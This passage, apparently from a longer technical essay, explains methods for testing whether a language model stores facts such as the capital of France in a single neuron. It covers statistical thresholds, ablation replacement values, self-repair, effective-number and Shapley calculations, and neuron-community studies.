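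Zheng and colleagues found their "STEM neuron" by fixing the activations of individual units at values from −2 to 2 and looking for one that affected science questions more than social science questions. They chose unit 894 in layer 12 of the 0.5B model. Fixing that unit changed 3.57 times as many answers in science as in social science. But the layer has 896 units, and the one with the most uneven effect will look specialised even if all the differences are due to chance. Zheng and colleagues call the finding preliminary and report no test of the unit on new questions.

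*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied that kind of test to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. An earlier project had produced descriptions for 300,000 neurons and scored each one on ten text samples. The test used 300 neurons from the 0.6 percent whose descriptions scored highest. On new sentences, a neuron fired for only 64 percent of the cases its description covered, and the description covered only half the cases in which the neuron fired. The original scores did not predict these results (the correlation was −0.1). In most tasks, neurons chosen for a concept by their GPT-4 descriptions affected GPT-2 XL's answers no more than random neurons did.

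The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false positives below 5 percent, the researcher can divide 0.05 by the number of neurons, which gives about 1 in 10.6 million. A neuron must then score about 5.2 standard deviations above average to pass. This threshold can exclude neurons with real but modest effects, though a hub should have a large effect.

Testing again on held-out prompts is often more practical. If the 530 components that passed by chance are given a second, independent test with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected number that pass again is 0.53. A third such test reduces it to about 0.0005. But new prompts only rule out components that passed by chance, so the researcher still has to compare France with closely related subjects such as Belgium.

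Repeating the search with shuffled country labels shows how good a winner has to be. After 1,000 shuffles, the real winner should beat at least 950 of the shuffled winners. This comparison allows for the number of neurons and for many of them behaving alike. It needs enough prompts, though, because there are only 252 ways to label five of ten prompts "France", so with ten prompts even a perfect result would occur by chance once in 252 times.

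Zheng and colleagues' experiment shows how much the choice of control units matters. The hubs look more than 45 times as important as random units. The most active units are a fairer comparison, and they account for a drop of at least 20 percent.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used several of these safeguards in a search for units involved in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe or want. They compared, for example, each unit's activation on stories about false beliefs with its activation on similar stories about outdated bus schedules. They corrected for the number of units and kept at most the top 1 percent. They repeated the search ten times, each time holding back a tenth of the stories. For most versions of the search, the difference in activation reappeared on the held-back stories in at least eight of the ten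 rounds. It reappeared in only five to seven rounds for stricter versions in which a unit had to pass every pairwise comparison between types of story.

Ablating the selected units in 20 models made them worse at theory of mind. The estimated loss was 0.25 on the scale of the team's statistical model, only 0.06 more than the loss from ablating an equal number of units with the smallest difference between the two kinds of story. Without this control, the whole loss would have seemed specific to the selected units, when only about a quarter of it was.

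The last safeguard is checking whether different methods find the same component. The selections made by the standard and strict versions of Tsvilodub and colleagues' search overlapped by 50 percent for one set of stories and 66 percent for another, far more than two random selections of 1 percent would. However, both versions used the same stories and activations, so any flaw in the stories would affect both. Agreement between a gradient method and causal tracing would be more convincing. Yona and colleagues' method, which ranks neurons by how stable their response to a name is, would add another kind of evidence.

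### Searching for answers that researchers already know

Researchers can also check a search method on a model in which they know the right answer. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) did this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* by planting information. They used 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older data. For each sentence, they chose a small random set of neurons and trained only those neurons' writing vectors until the model had memorized the sentence. They then counted how many of the chosen neurons each search method found.

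A second test used passages that models had memorised in ordinary training, so nobody knows which neurons hold them. A good method should find neurons whose ablation erases one passage and leaves other memorised passages intact. Five methods ranked in the same order on both tests, which suggests that methods that are better at locating planted information are also better at locating naturally memorised passages.

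One of the strongest methods, Hard Concrete, learns which neurons it can switch off while the model still reproduces the passage. In Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, it selected 0.5 percent of the neurons, or about 2,600. After these were ablated, the model could no longer reproduce 57.7 percent of the tokens in the target passage, but its recall of other passages was also damaged. This shows that a method can find neurons that matter for a passage without isolating neurons specific to it. The result doesn't rule out a smaller store, because each method had to select a fixed percentage of the neurons in every layer.

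*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, tests methods for finding circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together perform a task. The researchers trained a model to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" using a known circuit. They scored each method by how often it ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. A perfect method would score 1, and guessing should score about 0.5. The best method, a form of integrated gradients, scored 0.81. A method that measures only how similar one component's output is to another's input, with no intervention, scored 0.71.

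Measuring the exact effect of transplanting activations through one connection at a time scored 0.28, worse than the random ranking's 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they used fewer examples for this slow method, or because the effect of changing each connection alone does not predict the effect of changing several together. If an answer needs two neurons at once, ablating either one destroys it, and each gets credit for the whole answer. Redundant neurons get no credit, because the answer survives when only one is ablated. So even the 106 million runs for Qwen2.5-7B would not guarantee the right shortlist.

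Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on ordinary models. They kept only the components that a method ranked highest and measured how closely the result matched the full model, with 0 being a perfect match. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best methods scored 0.01 on sentences like the one about Mary and John but 0.18 on the harder of two sets of school science questions, where random rankings scored 0.74. The methods did worst on the science questions, which come closest to testing stored facts.

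*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that researchers in a competition based on this benchmark made further progress by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects. Both strategies favour candidates that don't depend on one method or one set of prompts.

Neither of these benchmarks contains a planted hub. Chang and colleagues scattered each sentence over random neurons in all layers, and Mueller and colleagues planted a circuit for a task that needs no stored facts. A closer test of the France claim would use two models that know the same facts about an invented country. Every answer would depend on a single neuron in the first model, while the facts would be spread over thousands of neurons in the second. Researchers could then measure how often each method finds the hub in the first model and how often it wrongly reports one in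 the second.

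## Removing the candidate and measuring what is lost

Suppose a search of Llama 3.1 8B has picked out one neuron that might supply the model's facts about France. The next step is to remove it and see which answers change. But the model's later layers always receive some number from that neuron, so the researcher has to choose a replacement value, and that choice affects how much damage the removal does.

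### Choosing a replacement value

Say the neuron's activation is 6 on "The capital of France is", 4 on "The capital of Japan is" and 4.5 on average over ordinary text. The main options answer different questions:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. What happens if the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream?
- Mean ablation sets it to 4.5. What does the model lose if the neuron adds its usual amount but no longer responds to the text?
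- Resample ablation uses the activation from a randomly chosen text. The question is the same as for mean ablation, but the value is one that really occurs. Single draws are noisy, so researchers average over many.
- Counterfactual ablation sets it to 4, the value for Japan. Does the model use the difference between this neuron's responses to France and to Japan?

Zero sounds neutral, but for this neuron it is an extreme value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale:

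λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the activations on the two prompts, and Δ is the second activation minus the first. The dose λ is +1 at the neuron's normal value for France, −1 at its value for Japan, and 0 at the midpoint. In this example m is 5 and Δ is −2, so the dose is −0.5 for mean ablation and −5 for zero ablation. Zeroing moves the activation three times as far as swapping in the value for Japan. If the neuron's activation never falls below 3 on real text, zeroing gives the later layers an input that never occurred in training.

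Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different prompt or as something unlike any text it has seen. To minimise spoofing, they searched for the constant that did the least harm. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as zeroing and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing therefore came from spoofing.

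Counterfactual ablation keeps the activation within its natural range, but it can miss a neuron the model depends on. If the neuron had an activation of 6 for both France and Japan, the swap would change nothing. The swap can also push the model towards a wrong answer, since a value typical of Japan may favour "Tokyo". Researchers should therefore use at least two methods, and removing a real hub should cause a large loss even under the methods that disturb the model less.

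### Negative multipliers

Some experiments multiply the neuron's activation by a number instead. Multiplying by 0 is the same as removing the neuron, and multiplying by a negative number reverses its contribution. Suppose "Paris" leads "Lyon" by 8 logits, and the neuron supplies 3 of them. Removing the neuron leaves a lead of 5, so the model still answers "Paris". Multiplying its activation by −2 changes its contribution from 3 to −6, which lowers the lead by 9 logits, so the model answers "Lyon". In general, multiplying by −c subtracts 1 + c times the neuron's direct contribution.

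The wrong answer in this example shows that a strong enough push against "Paris" can change the model's answer, but not that the model needed the neuron. In models whose neurons have two poles, a negative multiplier may also activate the opposite pole, which can have an unrelated function. Researchers should call such an experiment a reversal, state the multiplier, and report the result of plain removal beside it. They also can't infer the effect of a weak intervention from that of a strong one. Ahmad and colleagues found that effects were roughly proportional to the dose between +1 and −1 but levelled off beyond that. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that some experiments multiply features by as much as 15, and that many kinds of intervention push models outside their natural range.

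### Controls

The basic control is to ablate random neurons from the same layer, matched to the candidate for activation and for the length of their writing vectors. Without matching, ablating a control neuron that is nearly always close to zero would appear to do little harm, whatever the neuron does when active.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) matched their controls strictly in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. As a control for three attention heads, they drew 5,000 random sets of three and kept the 16 most similar in depth, in harm to the task and in how far their removal changed the model's output. They could match on harm because they were studying how other heads responded to it. A test of the France neuron measures harm to the answers, so matching on harm would erase the difference the researcher is looking for.

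It is not enough, though, to show that removing the candidate does more harm than removing random components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks behind six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating these did more harm than ablating random components of the same number and type. But ablating the components found for a different task did almost as much harm. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one search method and 5.4 with another. When they repeated the experiment with individual neurons, ablating a task's own neurons did far more harm than ablating another task's.

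Besides testing facts about other countries, the researcher should measure perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, and a value of 10 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If ablating the neuron raises perplexity from 10 to 10.1, it has done little damage to the model's general ability. If perplexity rises to 50, losing the facts about France is weak evidence that the neuron holds them, because the model has become much worse at predicting text in general. In some models, removing a handful of units makes all output collapse.

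A dose-response curve shows whether the loss grows with the size of the intervention. The researcher moves the activation from 6 towards its replacement in, say, four equal steps and records the lead of "Paris" at each one. If the neuron is a hub, the correct answer's lead should shrink on questions about France but stay level on questions about Japan. If it provides general support, the lead should shrink on both. Accuracy might not change at any step, even if the neuron supplied 5 of the 6 logits by which "Paris" leads, because "Paris" would still be ahead by 1.

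### Double dissociation

A selective loss, or single dissociation, can occur simply because one question was harder for the model than another. Suppose a model favors the correct capital by 6 logits for France but only 1 for Burkina Faso. Ablating neuron A lowers every such margin by 2 logits. The model now gets Burkina Faso wrong and France right, so A looks like a neuron for Burkina Faso, though it has nothing to do with either country.

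Suppose ablating neuron B has the reverse effect, so the model gets France wrong and Burkina Faso right. General damage large enough to overturn a lead of 6 would also have overturned a lead of 1, so difficulty can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

The original objection to A still applies, since B's effect doesn't make A any more specific. Comparing how much each lead changes would show that A lowers both by the same amount. Two access points, one for each country, would also produce a double dissociation.

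### Separate neurons for separate kinds of task

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. The language tasks covered grammar and word meaning, the formal tasks covered arithmetic, logic and code, the physical tasks covered everyday objects, and the social tasks covered other people's feelings, beliefs and norms.

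For each task, they ranked the MLP neurons by attribution patching at the last token of the prompt and took the top 0.1 percent, about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons per model. They then ablated one task's neurons while the model did a different task, replacing each activation with its value on a version of the prompt with a different correct answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were from different domains.

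They repeated the experiment with mean and zero ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage-point loss on other tasks in the same domain, and the second is the loss on tasks in other domains.

| Neurons ablated | Six models, counterfactual | Qwen2.5-32B, counterfactual | Qwen2.5-32B, mean | Qwen2.5-32B, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 / 0.5 | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
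| Formal | 32.0 / 3.0 | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 16.0 / 4.1 | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 7.9 / 2.0 | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods show the same pattern, but the size of the effect differs. Counterfactual ablation reduced accuracy within a domain two to eight times as much as the other methods did. Han and colleagues attribute this to the replacement values, which push the model towards the wrong answer. So the 25.9-point drop reflects how easily these neurons can mislead a model more than how much it loses without them.

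Differences in task difficulty probably don't explain the separation. Average accuracy before ablation was similar in all four domains, from 81 to 85 percent, and the dissociation held in both directions. Ablating language neurons hurt performance on language tasks but hardly affected the other domains, and ablating neurons from the other domains lowered language performance by only 0.4 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference across the six models was not statistically significant.

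Shared wording is a more serious worry, since tasks in one domain often use similar prompts. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by how many top neurons they shared and compared the groups with the four domains. Agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity scored at most 0.39. Some of the shared neurons may still help determine the form of the answer, such as a number after an arithmetic problem.

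The separation between domains also depends on how many neurons are ablated. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05 percent of neurons lowered scores by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points outside it. Ablating the top 5 percent lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the damage was much more general.

These results are strong evidence against a single all-purpose hub among the neurons. If every task depended on one neuron for its content, that neuron should be among the top neurons for language, and ablating those would have harmed every domain. Instead, the other domains lost half a point. The search could have missed a neuron with the same activation on both versions of every prompt, but such a neuron couldn't supply the information that distinguishes the two answers. The search could also have missed a hub that acts only at earlier positions in the prompt, because it scored neurons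 only at the last token.

Whole MLP blocks, by contrast, can be important for almost every task, since Li and Subramani found that different tasks relied on largely the same blocks. A hub for one subject also remains possible. None of the 46 tasks tests knowledge of a particular country, so a model could use separate neurons for grammar and physics and still rely on a single neuron for facts about France.

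### Self-repair

Removing a component often fails to reveal its contribution, because later components change their outputs when it is gone. Suppose the France neuron adds 4 logits to the lead of "Paris". When the neuron is removed, a later component that normally subtracts 2 from that lead stops doing so, an attention head adds 1 more than before, and a rescaling step adds 0.5. The lead falls by only 0.5, so the neuron looks unimportant.

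*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logits.

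Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied so much between tokens that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

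They also found a cause that doesn't involve backup. Before computing the logits, a model divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges what remains. This made up for about 30 percent of a head's direct contribution, a figure they treat as a rough guide. In one head they examined closely, zeroing had this effect on every token they measured and resample ablation had it on 91 percent, which is another reason to avoid zeroing.

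Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair comes from opposition that is already present in the intact model and weakens when components are ablated, rather than from a reaction to damage. They asked four models whether factual statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the preference for the right verdict. They then gradually changed these neurons' activations and measured how 81 later directions responded. The contributions of 68 directions changed roughly in proportion to the change in activation, and 52 of those worked against the original neurons. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron accounted for 53 percent of the preference, but it is a poor candidate for a store of facts. Its writing vector favours words such as "true" and "yes" over "false", so it probably passes on a verdict computed by other components.

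Whichever explanation is right, finding no loss is only weak evidence that a neuron is irrelevant. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that a neuron supplies the facts about France. Without self-repair, ablation would show a loss for 95 percent of neurons that supply the facts and 5 percent of those that don't. Finding no loss would then lower the probability from 50 to 5 percent. If self-repair hid the loss for half of the neurons that supply the facts, the same result would lower it only to 36 percent. The result would still show that the model can answer without the neuron, but the neuron might well supply the answer whenever it is present.

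### Freezing the later components

Researchers can test for self-repair by preventing it:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the outputs of the later components.
2. Ablate the neuron, let everything else respond, and measure the loss.
3. Ablate the neuron again, but hold the later components at their saved outputs.

If the loss is small in the second step and large in the third, self-repair was hiding the neuron's contribution. Gong and colleagues ran this test on three attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name in the Mary-and-John sentences. Removing the three heads lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Holding eight later heads at their normal outputs lowered it by a further 0.90 logits. Holding eight random heads instead lowered it by a further 0.27, although that result varied widely.

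Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ran a similar test on six sizes of Pythia. They ablated enough name-copying heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each model. They then held two groups of heads at their normal outputs: those that had responded most to the ablation and those that normally suppress the leading answer.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss with other heads free | Loss with responding heads frozen |
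|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the right name's lead grew slightly after ordinary ablation, so these heads would have appeared to contribute nothing. In the three largest, self-repair made up for only a third to a half of the removed contribution. If that trend holds for factual knowledge, finding no loss is more informative in a large model than in a small one. It may not hold, because these heads copy a name from the prompt, and the 70 percent that McGrath and colleagues measured for facts came from a model with 7 billion parameters.

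The frozen loss, too, reflects more than the component's contribution, because freezing creates its own unnatural state in which some heads keep responding to a signal that is no longer there. In the 2.8B model, the frozen loss was twice what the researchers had removed.

For the France neuron, the researcher also has to decide what to freeze. If the neuron acts at the position of "France", it can affect the answer only through attention heads that carry information to the last position. Freezing every later component would block that route and produce a loss of zero even if the neuron were a perfect hub. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing only selected heads and, as a control, froze heads that had barely responded. If the loss stays near zero with the compensating components frozen and the route from "France" to the answer still open, the evidence that the neuron is not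 a hub is much stronger. If the loss is large, the next experiment is to remove the neuron and its backups together.

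## Counting how many components a fact depends on

Ablating one neuron shows whether a model can answer without it. To tell whether the model uses a hub or a distributed representation, a researcher also needs to know how many other components contribute to the answer and how unequal their contributions are.

### The effective number of components

Suppose a researcher has measured how much each neuron adds to the lead of "Paris" over other cities. Dividing each effect by the total gives that neuron's share, p. The effective number of neurons is

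N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Economists use the same formula to describe how concentrated a market is, because squaring the shares gives small firms very little weight. If one neuron has a share of 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each, the squares add up to 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, so N is 1/0.40 = 2.5. With ten equal shares, the squares add up to 0.1, so N is 1/0.1 = 10. N equals the number of contributors when their shares are equal, and it falls towards 1 as one share approaches 1.

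The testable version of the France claim required one neuron to account for more than half of the total effect. This is always the case when N is below 2 and never the case when N is 4 or more. Between 2 and 4, it depends on how the effect is divided. For example, shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an N of 2.5 with one neuron above half, while shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give an N of 2.8 with none above half.

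N can also be small even when many neurons each contribute a little. If one neuron supplies half of the effect and 5,000 others supply 0.01 percent each, N is 4.0, but it takes 4,001 neurons to reach 90 percent of the effect. Researchers should therefore report N together with the largest share and the number of neurons needed to reach 90 percent.

Neurons that lower the answer's lead can make N less than one. Suppose three neurons add 6, 4 and −5 to the lead of "Paris". The total is 5, so their shares are 1.2, 0.8 and −1, and N is 0.32. The researcher can avoid this by calculating N separately for the neurons that raise the lead and those that lower it.

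Each fact can have a low N even if the facts don't share a hub. If each of 40 facts about France depended only on its own neuron, N would be 1 for every fact, but no neuron would matter for more than one of them. Applying the formula to each neuron's average share across the 40 facts would give an N of 40. If the facts shared a hub, both calculations would give an N close to 1.

### Copies, halves and triggers

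The formula assumes that each neuron has an effect of its own, which fails when neurons are redundant. Suppose neurons A and B each store the complete link from France to Paris. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies "Paris", but removing both loses the fact. Each neuron's measured effect is therefore zero, and if no other neuron has an effect, their shares are zero divided by zero. If removing a third neuron lowers the lead slightly, that neuron is credited with the whole effect, N is 1, and the least important of the three looks like a hub. Self-repair causes milder versions of the same error.

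Researchers can solve this problem by ablating every possible subset of the neurons: A alone, B alone, both and neither. To turn the results into shares, they can use the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. The researcher starts with all the neurons ablated, restores them one by one, and credits each neuron with the improvement when it is restored. A neuron's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Here, whichever neuron is restored first gets all the credit. A and B each come first in half of the orders, so each has a share of 0.5, and N is 2.

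However, A and B would also get 0.5 each if each held half of what the model needs and neither half was useful alone. To tell copies from halves, the researcher has to check the subsets for the smallest group of components that preserves the fact when all the others are removed, and the smallest group whose removal loses it.

| How the neurons support the fact | Fewest that keep it | Fewest removals that lose it | Shapley shares | N |
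|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron does everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two full copies | 1 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| Two halves, both needed | 2 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| A trigger and two full copies | 2 | 1 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 2 |
| Ten neurons, any seven enough | 7 | 4 | 0.1 each | 10 |

In the fourth row, neither copy does anything unless a third neuron, C, fires. C gets credit in the four of six orders where at least one copy is restored before it. A gets credit only in the order C, A, B. C therefore has two thirds of the credit, which passes the majority threshold, although it stores nothing about France. Counting can show that an answer depends heavily on one neuron, but not whether that neuron is a hub or an access point.

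Testing all subsets soon becomes impossible because each extra neuron doubles the number of subsets. Six neurons have 64 subsets, and 20 have about a million. Even testing just the pairs among the 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 105 billion runs. Researchers can instead estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, or first find a small group of neurons that seem to work together and test all the subsets of that group.

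### Small groups that share a task

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B without deciding in advance what they should do. The search had three steps:

1. For each of about 10 million prompts, they estimated every neuron's influence on the predicted next token by multiplying its activation by its gradient, and kept the top five neurons in each layer.
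2. They linked two neurons if both made the list for the same prompts much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. They ran an algorithm that divides a network into densely linked communities, at six settings from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

They then ran two tests of each community on new prompts. In the first, they zeroed the community's neurons. In the second, they zeroed the other neurons in the same layers, except for a few that are influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. A community passed on a prompt if the first test changed the prediction substantially and the second left it nearly unchanged. They measured change by the KL divergence, which is 0 when the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more from the originals.

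Many of the communities have fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers. One has six neurons, each in a different layer, that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Zeroing all six caused a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually did almost nothing. Keeping only these six and four of the generally influential neurons, out of the 86,016 in the six layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

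Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of this community on 100 prompts, keeping the other neurons in those layers zeroed. The table identifies each member by its layer.

| Members kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only 14 | 0.68 |
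| None | 4.56 |

Restoring only the neuron in layer 14 removes 86 percent of the extra divergence caused by losing all six neurons, so it is almost sufficient by itself. Yet removing it makes almost no difference when the other five are present. A researcher who ablated the six neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, while one who restored them one at a time might mistake the layer 14 neuron for a hub. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which neurons with unequal influence can partly replace one another.

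The community that copies names from earlier in the prompt is less robust. Removing just one of its neurons, in layer 23, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So a group can depend on a single neuron, and finding several neurons involved in a task does not show that the task would survive the loss of any one of them.

Most of these communities do not recall facts. At one of the six settings, 5,281 communities passed the test on at least ten new prompts, and a language model sorted them by function. It assigned 42.3 percent to common phrases such as "each other" and 19.5 percent to the suppression of particular words. Only 3.7 percent, or about 195 communities, fell under retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and copying as well as facts. Overall, the communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with about 3 percent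 for communities with shuffled members. Only 3.3 percent of prompts had a community that explained twelve or more layers.

The low share for facts could mean that facts involve more neurons than grammar does, but the method would also miss many facts stored in only a few neurons. It covered only the last token, so it could not find a neuron that acts at the token "France". It also detects only neurons that occur together on many prompts, which favours common grammatical patterns over the currency of a particular country. Shilov and colleagues speculate that models do dedicate small groups of neurons to frequent tasks with precise answers, to protect those tasks from interference, but they did not test this.

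### Circuits of neurons and connections

Researchers who already have a task in mind can rank the neurons by their estimated effect on it and see how far down the ranking they have to go. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which the model should prefer "does" to "do". They kept the highest-ranked neurons, set the others to their average activations, and calculated a score called faithfulness:

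faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

m is the lead of the right verb form over the wrong one. M is the full model, C is the model with only the chosen neurons responding to the text, and ∅ is the model with no neurons responding to it. A group that reproduces the full model's lead scores 1. They also calculated the same fraction with the chosen neurons ablated and the others intact, which should give 0 if the group includes everything that matters. The two fractions test whether the group as a whole is sufficient and necessary.

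About 200 neurons, or 0.04 percent of the model's total, came close to perfect scores on both measures. The number of distinct neurons may be smaller, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position. They needed more neurons to reach the same scores when they ranked them with integrated gradients than when they used a method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. A poor ranking puts useless neurons ahead of useful ones, so the count is an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient group.

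Besides grammatical agreement, Arora and colleagues studied a task that requires factual knowledge, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for separate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons' activations. The answer therefore depends on several sets in sequence. A researcher who ablated only the set for the state could mistake it for the place where the capital is stored, because the capital is hard to retrieve without the state.

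Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, counted connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Medium. They set the signal through each connection to zero in turn, and removed the connection permanently if the correct answer's log-probability hardly fell. The remaining connections formed a circuit for one type of knowledge. The circuits ranged from 92 connections for people's native languages to 573 for antonyms, with 451 for capital cities. Each contained less than a tenth of the network's connections. On the facts used to build them, the circuits ranked the right answer among the top ten 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 98 percent for the full model. On held-out facts, the averages were 47 percent for the circuits, 44 percent for the full model and zero for random circuits of the same size.

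The 451 connections for capitals are weak evidence against a single node, because one component inside an MLP block could send its output through hundreds of connections. On held-out capitals, both the circuit and the full model scored zero, so this test can't show whether the circuit covers capitals in general. For some other types of knowledge, the circuits did better than the full model on held-out facts. Yao and colleagues suggest that components outside the circuits had been adding noise.

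Cutting connections one at a time also hides copies. When the search reaches copy A, copy B is still present, so A looks unnecessary and the search drops it. B is then the only copy left, so the search keeps it. A different order could have left A instead. A circuit found this way can perform the task, but the model may contain other circuits that can too.

### Several routes to the same fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) gives direct evidence that models can retrieve the same fact in more than one way. It searches Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can produce a particular fact about it. The layers in a set were often not consecutive, and different sets worked equally well for the same subject and fact. A researcher who found only one of these sets could easily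 mistake it for the place where the model computes the fact.

Different routes may still rely on the same store. If every route includes layer 12, that layer could contain something indispensable. The researcher should list as many sufficient sets as possible and check whether any component belongs to all of them. A component missing from even one such set is not necessary for the fact.

Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and traced the recall of facts through several paths. They usually had to change many neurons to produce a wrong answer, which is strong evidence against the version of the France claim in which one neuron stores each fact. Single neurons could still give access to facts stored elsewhere.

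They also argue, against a common inference from such results, that individual neurons can be informative about a fact even when it is spread over many of them. Most of the neurons in their experiments represented concepts related to the fact, so those for the capital of France might include neurons for French places, for capital cities and for words that go with Paris. A researcher could then read off what each neuron contributes, unlike in the code with four units, where no single unit is informative on its own.

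If the parts of a distributed fact are readable, some of them may contribute to many facts, as a neuron for capital cities would, and others to only a few. Changing the shared parts would then harm other knowledge. Even when the parts are readable, a researcher may not have found all of them, and a neuron with a fitting label may contribute nothing to the answer.

The number of neurons that researchers must change to produce an error also depends on how confident the model was, not only on how distributed the fact is. Suppose "Paris" leads by 6 logits, the capital of Burkina Faso leads by 1, and every neuron involved adds 0.35. Removing 3 neurons would make the model get Burkina Faso wrong, but getting France wrong would take 18, even though the two facts could be equally distributed. Comparing the share of the lead that each neuron supplies would avoid this mistake.

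### Neurons per token

Researchers debating whether neurons are interpretable have also counted how many neurons a model uses at once. Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8 percent) in each layer's chosen experts, and loss rose by 2.9 percent.

inneratom-ai turned this into a comparison of 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The measure was how many neurons each model has to keep on every token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. The table covers the dense families, whose models run all their neurons on every token.

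| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

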